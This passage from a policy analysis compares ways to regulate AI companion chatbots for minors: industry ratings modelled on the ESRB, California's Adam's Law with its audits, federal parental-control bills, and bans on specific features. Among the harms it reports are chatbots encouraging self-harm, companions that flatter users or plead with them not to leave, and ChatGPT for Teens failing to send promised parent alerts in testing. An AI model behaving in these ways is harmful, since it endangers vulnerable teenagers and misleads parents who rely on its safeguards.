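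The 1993 hearing gives this argument some support, since senators described Night Trap as far more brutal than it was. But Ambrose accepts in the same report that children's suicides and other recent events "establish a clear need for effective chatbot regulations", so the charge of panic concerns the remedies rather than the danger itself.

Ambrose's best point against a ban is that chatbots vary. Every cigarette contains the same dangerous compounds, so a single rule for minors makes sense, but one chatbot may handle a suicidal teenager far better than another. If so, a ban would remove the safer chatbots too, while a standard could distinguish them from the rest.

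ITIF wants the industry to write its own standards, as makers of manufacturing equipment have done. Meta requires a parent's approval before teenagers can talk to its AI characters, and OpenAI estimates users' ages and adjusts its models' behavior accordingly. Ambrose wants coalitions of companies to turn separate measures like these into shared minimum rules. The rules would cover what companies disclose about emotional dependency and what a chatbot does when a user mentions self-harm. Companies whose products offer emotional support would also consult clinicians.

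Ambrose also supports several laws, including one requiring devices to offer a "child flag" that signals to apps that the user is underage, and favors rules that make chatbots refer suicidal users to crisis services. Ambrose does not propose a rating board. The report strengthens the case for common industry standards but adds little to the case for labeling products with the results.

### What Lieberman thought of the ESRB

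Supporters of a rating body can quote Joe Lieberman, the former US senator who threatened the game industry with a law. For the ESRB's twentieth anniversary in 2014, he said its ratings showed that "industry self-regulation is not only possible, but can be highly effective", according to GameSpot's *ESRB Turns 20, Former US Senator Praises the Group*. In December 2006, when he and Hillary Clinton helped launch an advertising campaign for the ratings, the ESRB quoted him as calling the ratings "the most comprehensive in the media industry".

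The praise carries weight because Lieberman had been the industry's best-known critic in Congress. But at the 2006 launch he said he was still worried about minors playing violent games meant for older players, and The Escapist noted that the senators were then working to limit sales of such games to minors. In a letter to the board, Lieberman, Brownback and Bayh asked whether three reviewers were enough for the most violent games and how often reviewers disagreed. As a senator, Lieberman valued the ratings as information for parents but wanted more than that, and his warmest praise came after he left office.

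Supporters have better evidence than his opinion in the FTC's later tests, which found that game shops turned away most underage buyers.

The ESRB has apparently made no public statement about rating chatbots, but it has taken its methods beyond console games before. According to its timeline, the trade association for American wireless carriers commissioned it to build a rating system for mobile apps. However, a decision it made in March 2026 suggests that AI companions would fit its approach badly. The European game rating system, PEGI, had decided to automatically give a rating of 16 to games with loot boxes, which are paid packages of random items. The ESRB declined to follow, telling a reporter that the change "could be confusing" for parents (Wccftech, *The ESRB Won’t Follow PEGI in New Ratings Rules Over Loot Boxes*).

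The board's reason was that its age ratings concern a game's content and how the game presents it (WN Hub, 2026). It lists features such as loot boxes and contact with other users separately, as "interactive elements". Under the same approach, the features that make a companion resemble a friend, such as its memory of past chats, might appear in small print next to the age rating without changing it.

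### The AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative

BBB National Programs is running the closest thing to an effort to found a rating body for chatbots. Its Children's Advertising Review Unit, which warned Sega and Nintendo in early 1993, reminded companies in May 2024 that its guidelines on advertising and privacy for children under 13 also applied to generative AI. The unit then spent 15 months discussing the subject with toy, gaming, food, streaming and advertising technology companies, including Hasbro and Nickelodeon, according to BBB National Programs (2025).

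The group's product was a risk matrix, BBB National Programs' *Generative AI & Kids* (2025). It covers eight areas:

- misleading advertising
- paid influencers
- privacy
- bias and general safety
- mental health and development
- manipulation and overspending
- harmful content
- lack of transparency

Each area has questions for a company to ask itself and steps to reduce the risk. A company developing social companions, for instance, should ask whether its product replaces human contact. It should also test for effects on well-being, avoid addictive design and "avoid designing chatbots to mimic human interaction".

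A company could hardly follow that last piece of advice and keep selling AI companions. The advice was probably easy for a group of toy and entertainment brands to give. The matrix is also guidance, with no label for products that follow it, and by its own description it does not resolve every situation.

In October 2025 the organization expanded the project to cover chatbots, companions and teenagers, and moved it to its charitable foundation, the Center for Industry Self-Regulation. The foundation had earlier paid for a paper by Turner Lee (2024) that compared film, music and game labels. The paper recommended that social media companies convene an independent body, with government and civil society involved, to consider similar labels.

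Mary Engle, the organization's head of policy, argues that companies' own measures are "not enough". Children can get around parental controls, open new accounts or switch to another app. In *AI Chatbot Companions*, Engle presents the initiative as an alternative to waiting for slow and inconsistent legislation or trusting AI companies to police themselves. The difference from self-policing is central to the supporters' case, because a company that signs up to a common standard can at least be caught breaking it, but answers to nobody for a safety page it writes itself.

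The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative* invites chatbot developers, consumer brands, mental health professionals, and industry and consumer groups to take part. A May 2026 presentation, *AI Companion Tech Governance* (Engle, Atleson and Evans, 2026), outlined a two-phase plan. Participants would first agree on safeguards for chatbots that children and teenagers use. The organizers would then publish the safeguards, ask companies to adopt them and set up some form of outside accountability. Both phases were still marked "Proposed", and the presentation named no AI developer that had joined.

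By December 2026, about 14 months after the organization announced the wider project, the initiative had apparently issued no standard and rated no chatbot. The game companies, which had a simpler product to rate and faced the threat of a bill, went from the first Senate hearing to a working plan for the ESRB in less than eight months.

### The charge of self-serving certification

Critics expect a board funded by companies to give them what they want. The companies' lobbying gives this suspicion some basis. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their main products. Allie Maloney, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), calls for legal duties rather than voluntary commitments.

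Frazier himself asks what would stop a rating system from becoming "certification theater". In ProMarket, he answers with rules about who controls the body. It would publish its criteria, base them on evidence and revise them regularly. Auditors, researchers and consumer advocates would review its methods and results. A council of large and small developers, state regulators, consumer advocates and academics would run it, serving staggered, temporary terms so that no group becomes entrenched. His precedent is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. It divides votes equally among industry, environmental and community groups and requires agreement across all three.

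State attorneys general would use existing laws against deceptive business practices to prosecute companies that faked or misrepresented a rating. They would also check that the rating board applied its standards. Frazier concedes that they would need engineers and data scientists for this, and suggests that states and Congress pay for them.

Prosecutors can deal with false labels more easily than with lenient criteria, because a chatbot that meets weak criteria is accurately labeled and there is no deception to punish. The makeup of the council therefore matters more than the threat of prosecution. Frazier's council would be far less of an industry body than the ESRB, and it is unclear why AI companies would volunteer for a board they could not control. They would more readily join a board they controlled, but it would deserve less trust.

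BBB National Programs' record is good evidence that a private body can do serious checking. Its children's unit was the first organization the FTC approved to run a "safe harbor" under the federal law on children's online privacy. BBB National Programs (2026) describes a full audit of each company's relevant products, followed by continuing monitoring. But Congress wrote the privacy rules and the FTC approves the programs, so the arrangement is co-regulation. The organization's scheme for AI in hiring has no such law behind it, and employers and vendors certify themselves, according to BBB National Programs' *Emerging Programs and Initiatives*.

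Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposes a compromise. A state or federal government would set safety goals and authorize several private verifiers, independent of both industry and government, to work out how to measure them. Companies could then apply for a seal of approval, which might bring some protection from lawsuits. Companies would no longer set the standard themselves, but they might shop around for the easiest verifier unless the government was ready to withdraw a verifier's authorization.

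Outsiders have begun rating chatbots without the industry's help. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and promised stronger protections, including alerts to parents about dangerous chats. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play, but the testers received no parent alerts when they discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent account. The assessment rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

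The result supports Frazier's claim that parents cannot judge these products from what companies tell them. It also weakens the claim that the industry has to supply the missing information. An industry board would still have advantages over an outside tester, because its members could agree to share their internal test results with it and to display its label wherever teenagers sign up.

### The facts the case depends on

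Supporters assume that a rating will stay accurate, but a company can change the model behind a chatbot at any time. Frazier proposes updating the rating standard in numbered versions, but parents still would not know whether a chatbot rated "child-safe" last month behaves as it did when an evaluator tested it.

They also assume that parents will see the label and act on it. Figures from the ESRB are encouraging. In a 2025 survey by Hart Research, 83 percent of parents whose children play video games knew of the ratings, and 77 percent regularly checked them before buying a game. But parents were reporting their own habits, and those habits concern purchases, whereas a teenager can open a free chatbot without asking anyone for money. Ambrose, who favors industry standards, thinks most people ignore warning labels on chatbots and compares them to the cookie notices that users click away. An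 age rating may work better than a warning in the middle of a chat because it is aimed at parents deciding whether to allow a product, but only where parents make that decision.

Companies must also want to join, and must lose something if they cheat or leave. Game publishers had reason to comply because they needed licenses from console makers and shelf space in big shops. Frazier relies on customers and lower legal risk to motivate AI companies, but no AI company has yet shown that these are enough.

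Finally, the danger has to come from differences between products that an evaluator can detect. If one chatbot encourages self-harm and another refers the user to a crisis line, parents can learn something useful from a rating. But if the danger comes mainly from a lonely teenager's growing attachment to any effective companion, a label will help only when it keeps that teenager from using one.

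## The case for parental controls and outside audits required by law

A voluntary label helps only if companies want one. Supporters of a middle position would let teenagers keep using AI companions but legally require operators (the companies that make the chatbots available to users) to meet certain conditions. Someone other than the operator would check compliance. Congress never tried this approach, called co-regulation, with video games.

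California adopted this approach on September 10, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, presumably named after Adam Raine. State Senator Steve Padilla wrote the bill with two members of the Assembly. In *A Victory for Children*, from Padilla's office, the three legislators presented it as the country's most comprehensive protections for children who use chatbots. The state Senate approved the final version 39 to 0.

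### What Adam's Law requires

The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, with a few exceptions such as customer service bots. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general assistants as well as apps sold as companions. Covering general assistants matters because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Character.AI. Operators must work out each user's age or give everyone the law's protections for users under 18.

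An operator's duties begin before release, with a written assessment of the risks to children. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, names the harms to look for:

- physical or financial harm
- severe psychological or emotional harm
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- illegal discrimination

The assessment must summarize the results of any tests for each harm and explain the operator's methods. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks, which are standard tests anyone can run, must justify running no others. Every operator must then take reasonable steps to address the risks it found, and must repeat the process whenever an update materially changes what the chatbot does.

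Operators can keep the assessment private, but they must publish a child safety policy that describes in general terms how the chatbot prevents harm, how the operator identifies children and what the default settings are.

They also need a crisis protocol that includes a clear referral to a suicide hotline or similar service. If an operator concludes that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must tell the child about any alert, and it may not send one that would put the child at risk of serious harm. It must also keep records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years, which would give families evidence if they later sued.

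The default settings for children deal with the features that make a companion resemble a friend:

- The companion does not carry earlier conversations over into new ones.
- It sends no push notifications.
- One session lasts an hour at most.
- A child gets two hours a day across all of the operator's companions.

Users aged 16 and 17 can reopen a stored conversation, provided the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile of them. Only a parent with a linked account can change the defaults. Parents can also shut off access for a child under 16.

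Other rules apply regardless of what parents want. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, flattering the child excessively, discouraging breaks or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. They also may not sell personal information collected from children through the chatbot. On its face, that rule would have kept minors' chats out of an auction like Character.AI's.

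| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The law takes effect |
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, safety policies, crisis protocols, defaults, parental controls and limits on the use of data become compulsory |
| January 1, 2028 | Operators must have tested whether children and parents can find and use the safety features; the attorney general must have opened a public complaint system |
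| January 1, 2029 | Large operators must have completed a first audit of chatbots already on the market |
| January 1, 2032 | Smaller operators lose their exemption from audits |

California's minors may have fewer protections written specifically for them in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026. SB 243, the state's first companion chatbot law, introduced the three-hour reminder for known minors and required operators to take reasonable measures against showing minors sexually explicit content. Adam's Law repeals those provisions when it takes effect in January 2027, but their replacements don't start until July. SB 243's suicide protocol, which covers users of all ages, stays in force throughout.

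### Who audits the operators

The audit idea predates the ballot measure that Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed together in early 2026. A 2025 California Legislature analysis of SB 243 describes a draft that required regular audits by an independent third party, with a free public summary. Legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill.

The idea returned in 2026 with SB 1119, but the bill's audit requirements weakened as it moved through the legislature. In the spring, the bill required an audit every year, according to an analysis for the California Senate. Another California Legislature analysis describes a version that required the attorney general to write rules on auditors' independence, their qualifications and how they should judge compliance. Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators made it less prescriptive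 and burdensome, and American Innovators Network objected to the cost for startups, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The law that Newsom signed requires an audit every two years, exempts operators with revenue under $500 million until 2032 and leaves out the attorney general's rules. The lobbying probably contributed to these changes, though legislators may have had their own reasons.

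A companion AI law, AB 1405, now governs who may conduct the audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer or conduct the audits the law covers. They may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or business tie would be likely to impair their independence. An earlier draft would also have barred them from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The agency can investigate misconduct and remove auditors from the register. But the first audits under Adam's Law are due by the same date the register must open, so operators that finish on time may well use auditors who have not yet had to register.

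The operator has to arrange the audit, so in practice it will choose and pay the auditor. The legislature wrote two versions of the audit section, and the passage of AB 1405 determined which one applies. The version that applies relies on AB 1405's more general rules about conflicts of interest. It omits two clauses from the other version, which forbade operators to make the fee depend on the result and required the lead auditor to certify the findings under penalty of perjury.

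Auditors report on whether the operator has set up policies that meet the law's requirements and has followed them. The operator keeps the full report but must give the attorney general a summary within 30 business days and post a "high-level summary" on its website within 90 days. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause but must keep it confidential, and the operator may black out trade secrets.

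Auditors don't have to give grades, and operators don't have to write their summaries in a common format, so parents who want to compare two companions will learn less from an audit than they could from a good label. A rating board could use audits to check its labels, but only if operators agreed to share the reports.

The penalties are heavier than any a voluntary scheme could threaten. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent failure that affected 10,000 children could cost an operator $50 million. Families can also sue for actual harm if an operator breaks the rules on crisis protocols, default settings or a companion's conduct. Only prosecutors can act under this law if an operator merely skipped an audit or wrote a careless risk assessment.

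### The CHATBOT Act and the SAFE KIDS Act

One bill in Congress focuses on parents and another on audits. Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Curtis and Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff introduced the first, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), on April 28, 2026. As introduced, it would let a child under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account controlled by a parent. A teenager aged 13 to 17 could have an ordinary account, but the operator would first have to notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent. Parents could withdraw consent later, and operators would have to close existing accounts that lacked it.

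A family account would let parents limit the time a child spends with the chatbot, turn off notifications and reward badges, block payments and stop the chatbot from starting conversations. Parents could also decide how long it remembers what the child has typed. They could read every conversation in full, with tools to help analyze them, and would get an alert if the child tried to get around the controls. All settings would start at the most protective level. For a teenager whose parent consented but did not open a family account, the limits on time, notifications and similar features would stay fixed at that level.

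The bill doesn't specify the most protective time limit, which, read literally, could be zero. It also covers only services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, so it would cover ChatGPT but might not cover Meta's AI characters, which are part of a social network.

The CHATBOT Act, as introduced, requires no outside audit. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* describes a duty added later to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide.

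Curtis and Schiff put audits into a separate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, which they unveiled on June 23, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Under the bill, which resembles Adam's Law, operators would assess risks before launch, before major updates and once a year (Senator John Curtis's office, *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*). They would also offer parental settings and undergo an independent audit every year, twice as often as in California, under the FTC's oversight. The two senators also sponsored the CHATBOT Act, which Schiff called a "first step", so they evidently do not regard parental control as a substitute for outside checks.

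Neither bill is law. The House passed its own child-safety package, the KIDS Act, on June 29, 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, reports that the vote was 267 to 117 and that the House had removed a duty of care, a general obligation to protect young users from harm that senators considered essential. On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved four bills of its own, including the CHATBOT Act, which passed unanimously. The SAFE KIDS Act was not among them. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

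By early December the full Senate had apparently not voted on either the CHATBOT Act or the House package. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported in November that senators hoped to pass a child-safety measure as part of the annual defense bill. That measure would help victims of sexual abuse sue online platforms, but it does not regulate companions. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

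### The argument from parental authority

When the sponsors introduced the CHATBOT Act, Cruz said Congress had a chance to "put parents back in control", and Curtis wanted "parents—not algorithms" to be in charge, according to Senator John Curtis's office. The view behind these slogans, that parents should decide, is a serious one.

A parent knows whether a particular 14-year-old is lonely, impulsive or grieving, and whether an hour with a chatbot replaces homework or replaces friends. No legislator or rating board can know that. Families also disagree in good faith about sex, religion and how much independence a teenager should have. A ban applies one rule to all of them, while an age rating is based on a stranger's estimate of what suits a typical child. A companion also behaves a little like a person in the child's life. Parents normally expect to know who spends two hours a night talking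 to their son, and on this view they are entitled to know even when it is a computer program.

Federal privacy law already requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, and the CHATBOT Act uses the same definition of consent. Extending the consent requirement to 17-year-olds is a larger step, but the bill has support from groups that rarely agree, including Concerned Women for America and the American Federation of Teachers.

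The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the CHATBOT Act forces one parenting model on every family (Mullin, 2026). This is partly right, because the bill would impose a consent procedure on every family, but it would leave most of the choices after that to parents. A mother who trusts her 16-year-old to open an account alone would still have to go through the procedure, but she could then open a family account, relax the settings and never read the chats.

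### When parents do nothing

Parents who never open the controls are a harder problem, because a teenager can start using a free chatbot without involving them.

Adam's Law and the CHATBOT Act treat teenagers with inattentive parents differently. Under Adam's Law, in California, a teenager with no linked parent can still use a companion, but with no memory, no notifications and a two-hour limit. These defaults provide most of the protection, and parental controls mainly let parents loosen them. Under the CHATBOT Act, a teenager whose parent ignores the request for consent can't get an account.

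California's rule seems better for a neglected teenager. A teenager who cannot get a parent's consent has a reason to claim to be 18, and an adult account has none of the protections. The CHATBOT Act does not require operators to check ages. It applies when they know, or reasonably should know, that a user is a minor, so a plausible false birthday may be enough to avoid the law's protections. Under California's rule, a parent may lift every limit just to end an argument, but the rules on a companion's conduct would still apply.

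It is unclear how many parents would use such controls or how much good they would do. The bill's sponsors seem to accept this. According to a Senate Commerce Committee summary (2026), the bill would order the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, to report on how well family account settings work, so Congress would get the findings after it had made the settings compulsory.

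Controls can also fail parents who do use them. A parent who relied on the alerts that ChatGPT for Teens failed to send in testing could easily have assumed nothing was wrong. The best reason to combine controls with audits is that a family has no practical way to check whether an alert works before they need it.

### Teenagers who need privacy from their parents

Letting parents read a record of conversations is the most powerful control in the CHATBOT Act, and the one most likely to do harm. A parent who reads it might notice weeks of talk about suicide in time to act, but might also discover that a daughter is gay, or that she has asked whether what happens at home counts as abuse. As introduced, the bill has no exception for a parent who is the source of the danger. It also gives the parent of a 17-year-old with a family account the same access as the parent of a 9-year-old.

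Teenagers who know that a parent can read everything may keep quiet or move to a service that their parents haven't heard of. Either would undo the benefit of monitoring, because teenagers have the most reason to hide the conversations that a parent most needs to see. Few children in Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey said they would turn to a chatbot first with a personal problem, so monitoring would harm a minority, but probably the teenagers with the fewest other people to ask.

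Adam's Law handles this more carefully. It does not make operators give parents a running transcript, and its exception for dangerous alerts protects a child whose parent might react violently. But a parent can still request the child's data under California's general privacy law. The U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act 2.0*, a bill from Senators Husted and Kim, would require operators of companions to notify a parent whenever a minor expressed suicidal thoughts, with no exception for danger at home. Congress could add California's exception to both federal bills and still keep the alerts.

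### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The objection to a rating board funded by the companies it rates also applies to California's auditors. An auditor who finds serious faults may lose the client two years later, and a reputation for leniency may attract several new clients.

The incentive is worse than at the ESRB in one respect. Console publishers had only one board, so they could not take a game to a more lenient one. Operators will be able to choose among any number of registered auditors. The state could weaken the incentive by assigning auditors itself and billing operators, but Adam's Law does not do this.

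Auditors have one clear advantage over an industry board because they cannot write the standard. If the law bars a companion from expressing romantic interest in a child, no auditor can permit a small amount of it. But much of the law is vaguer. It requires "reasonable" measures and "reasonably" effective mitigation, and an auditor who wants to keep a client can interpret both words generously. Auditors must also examine the operator's own tests but do not have to run new ones. Tests by an unfriendly outsider such as the Youth AI Safety Institute may reveal more than a complete set of policies.

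The law requires an audit every two years and an extra one before any major change that increases the risk to children. But the operator decides in its own risk assessment whether the risk has increased, and an operator in a hurry to release a new model has a strong reason to conclude that it has not.

The exemption for smaller operators may matter more than any of this. Judging by its auction price, Character.AI would almost certainly have fallen below the $500 million threshold, and most other apps sold specifically as companions are probably below it too. Until 2032, the audits will mainly cover the makers of general assistants. Smaller companies will have to follow the other rules, but no outsider will routinely check that they do.

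Any operator can also avoid the audits, and nearly all of the law's other new duties, by identifying minors and keeping them out. Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors before the law existed. A company with few young customers may well find it cheaper to exclude them than to comply.

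## The case for banning features or keeping minors out

Supporters of a ban would be glad to see a company exclude minors. They argue that the features that make a companion appealing also cause the harm, so neither a label nor an audit can make it safe for a 14-year-old. Nintendo could replace the blood in Mortal Kombat with sweat and still sell a fighting game, but a companion that showed no affection, remembered nothing and never asked how the user felt would keep little of what makes it a companion.

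An age rating would also do little for a teenager who was already attached. A parent might read the label when the child installs the app, but the relationship Megan Garcia described in her lawsuit grew over months. An accurate content descriptor such as "simulated affection" might attract a lonely teenager to the app.

Some legislators have also lost patience with voluntary promises. In April 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, cited the record of social media companies when he told colleagues "I'm done with 'trust us'", according to his office.

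### The Brookings proposal

Gaia Bernstein, a law professor, set out a detailed version of this position in May 2026 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, describes three layers of harm:

- **Missing guardrails:** a chatbot encourages self-harm or engages a minor in sexual role-play.
- **Design that keeps people talking:** it presents itself as human, flatters users and may plead with them not to leave.
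- **Lost social skills:** teenagers learn from arguments and embarrassment with their peers, and a companion that always reassures them gives them no practice.

Bernstein criticizes most laws for addressing only the guardrails. Even a filter that caught every mention of suicide would not stop a teenager from withdrawing from friends.

Drug companies must prove their products are safe and effective before selling them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software in a similar way only if the designers intend it for a medical purpose, and most companies that make AI companions do not. Bernstein would have regulators look at a product's effect on health, whatever its maker intended, a test that could cover ChatGPT as well as Replika.

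Before launch, a company would have to show that its companion stayed within guardrails, did not encourage excessive use and did not displace human relationships. The last would be very hard to prove because effects on a teenager's friendships could take years to appear. The company might replace the underlying model several times in those years, whereas a drug stays the same throughout its trials. If regulators required full proof, they would in practice keep companions away from minors, but they would learn little about social development from a few weeks of testing.

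Bernstein considers recalls more urgent than approval because many companions are already in use. Companies would have to report harmful effects and perhaps how many hours people spend with a companion. An agency could order a dangerous product off the market. Car makers already fix some recalled vehicles through remote software updates, and an operator could switch off a companion's memory or displays of affection the same way.

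Agencies rarely need to force a recall, since companies usually act voluntarily when they know an order could follow. Lieberman's bill put similar pressure on the game companies in 1994. That pressure ended once the ESRB was running, but an agency would keep its power to order recalls.

No American agency has the power to recall AI companions, and Bernstein leaves open whether the FDA, the FTC or a new body should have it. Bernstein argues that bills banning companions for minors already work as recalls, because a company can redesign its product and bring it back.

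A ban is only partly comparable to a product recall. A recall normally follows a finding that a particular product is defective, while a ban on all companions for minors also covers products that nobody has tested. A company with good evidence that its companion was harmless would have no agency to submit that evidence to. A ban on particular features is closer to a recall, because a company can remove the features and keep its young users.

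### Why a safer companion may lose users

Bernstein's argument about competition is the most relevant to an industry rating body. Many companies want users to stay as long as possible, and increasingly plan to sell advertising. If one company makes its companion less flattering and easier to leave, users will move to a rival that hasn't. Bernstein concludes that no company can raise its standards alone and that only regulation can raise them for everyone.

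The history of Mortal Kombat supports the first half of that conclusion. After Sega's gory version outsold Nintendo's, Nintendo allowed all the violence in the sequel, and the warning label on the box may have made that decision easier.

The evidence from AI companies is thinner. Bernstein attributes a change in how ChatGPT responds to suicidal thoughts to competition for users, but that is an inference about OpenAI's motives. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, less than a year after closing its open-ended chats to minors, but it had always struggled to make a profit, as Harrison Dupré noted. The incentive also depends on how a company earns money. A service that sells advertising gains from each extra hour of use, while extra hours from a flat-fee subscriber add to the operator's computing bill. That operator still wants subscribers to renew, though, and someone attached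 to a companion is likely to do so.

Console makers also held every competing game publisher to the ratings without regulation, by refusing to license unrated games. Bernstein's argument is therefore strong against a label that each AI company can ignore, but much weaker against an industry standard that no serious competitor could avoid.

### New York's twelve prohibited features

On October 28, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which restricts how chatbots can behave with minors. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Assembly passed it unanimously. Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", though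 his organization helped write it (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) gives the text. With users under 18, a chatbot may not:

1. suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, even as a fictional character
2. claim or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
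3. present opinions as its own or make emotional appeals
4. flatter the user
5. bring up the user's emotions unprompted
6. use personal or health information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session
7. mislead minors about being a machine without feelings
8. simulate companionship in any other way that the attorney general prohibits by regulation
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
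10. encourage the user to keep secrets, withdraw from others or avoid seeking help
11. put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails
12. produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit material

The first eight rules restrict how a companion can imitate a relationship, whereas an age rating would only describe the imitation. They apply regardless of what a child's parents want. California's Adam's Law lets a parent restore a companion's memory, but New York's bill does not.

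The bill covers any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it includes general assistants. It exempts tools that businesses use internally. It also exempts customer service bots and research or technical aids, but only if they cannot respond on other subjects.

An operator may provide the prohibited features only to users it has found to be adults by an approved method. Everyone else, including adults who refuse the check, gets the same restricted chatbot as a child. The operator can take a user's word that they are under 18. Until the state's detailed rules take effect, it must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. After the check, it must delete the information collected unless another law requires keeping it.

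The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. The bill does not specify whether a violation means one message, one child or one feature, so the total for the same conduct could vary widely. The attorney general can also ask a court to make a company give up its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. For an AI company, losing a model could cost far more than the fines. The bill does not give families a right to sue.

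The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, about nine weeks after Hochul signed it. Operators have much less time to prepare than in California, where the main duties start in July.

### Connecticut's test of what a chatbot can do

Most states with companion laws ask operators to take reasonable measures against harmful conversations. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in 2027, instead forbids offering minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). One of these is offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

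Suppose a tester tries 1,000 times to draw a chatbot into a prohibited conversation and succeeds once. In a state that requires reasonable measures, the company can point to the 999 refusals. In Connecticut, the one success is evidence that the chatbot is capable of the conversation, even if no child ever had it. Connecticut's standard is closer to Bernstein's idea of judging a product before it harms anyone.

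The test could also be too strict. A language model can give some answer to almost any prompt, so a literal reading might keep nearly every companion away from minors. The words "reasonably foreseeable" soften the test, but courts may have to decide by how much.

### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, a bill that Josh Hawley sponsors in the US Senate and Richard Blumenthal helped write, would go further by barring minors from AI companions altogether. Hawley's office reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on April 30, 2026, while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The vote was 22 to 0, according to Roll Call.

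The committee's version, published by the U.S. Congress, would require operators to freeze every existing companion account on the day the law took effect. To reopen an account, users would have to prove that they were adults with an identity document, or with age information from a bank, device or app store that was based on such a document. Other reliable methods might also qualify, but typing in a date of birth would not. Operators would have to keep out anyone they found to be a minor, even if a parent consented.

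The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 per violation, up from $100,000 in the original bill. Separate criminal provisions cover chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or urge them to kill or injure themselves. States could keep laws that protect users at least as well as the bill does, so New York's rules would probably stay in force.

The committee narrowed the definition of a companion to a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction. The chatbot must also show lasting affection, respond to the user's emotional disclosures, or present itself as a continuing character. A general assistant might still qualify. A student who tells ChatGPT that he is afraid of failing chemistry is making an emotional disclosure, and a warm enough reply could look like an emotional interaction.

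By early December 2026, the full Senate had apparently not voted on the GUARD Act. Like the CHATBOT Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### The first twelve state laws

Tobey and colleagues compared the companion laws that twelve states had passed by September 1, 2026. These include California's and New York's earlier laws, but not Adam's Law or S9051B, which came later.

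| Requirement | States |
|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | All twelve |
| Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help | All twelve |
| Give minors extra protection | All except New York and Rhode Island |
| Respond more strongly to repeated or severe signs of crisis | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon |
| Use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age | Colorado; Georgia only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content |
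| Keep minors from companions foreseeably capable of specified harms | Connecticut |

The extra protections for minors are usually parental controls and reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for longer use. Some of these address dependence as well as missing guardrails. But the most common rule, a notice that the companion is an AI, does little about attachment, because a teenager can know that a companion is a program and still prefer it to other people.

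More laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the forum, told LaCasse that California's and New York's new laws were the most comprehensive so far (*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

### Australia and Italy

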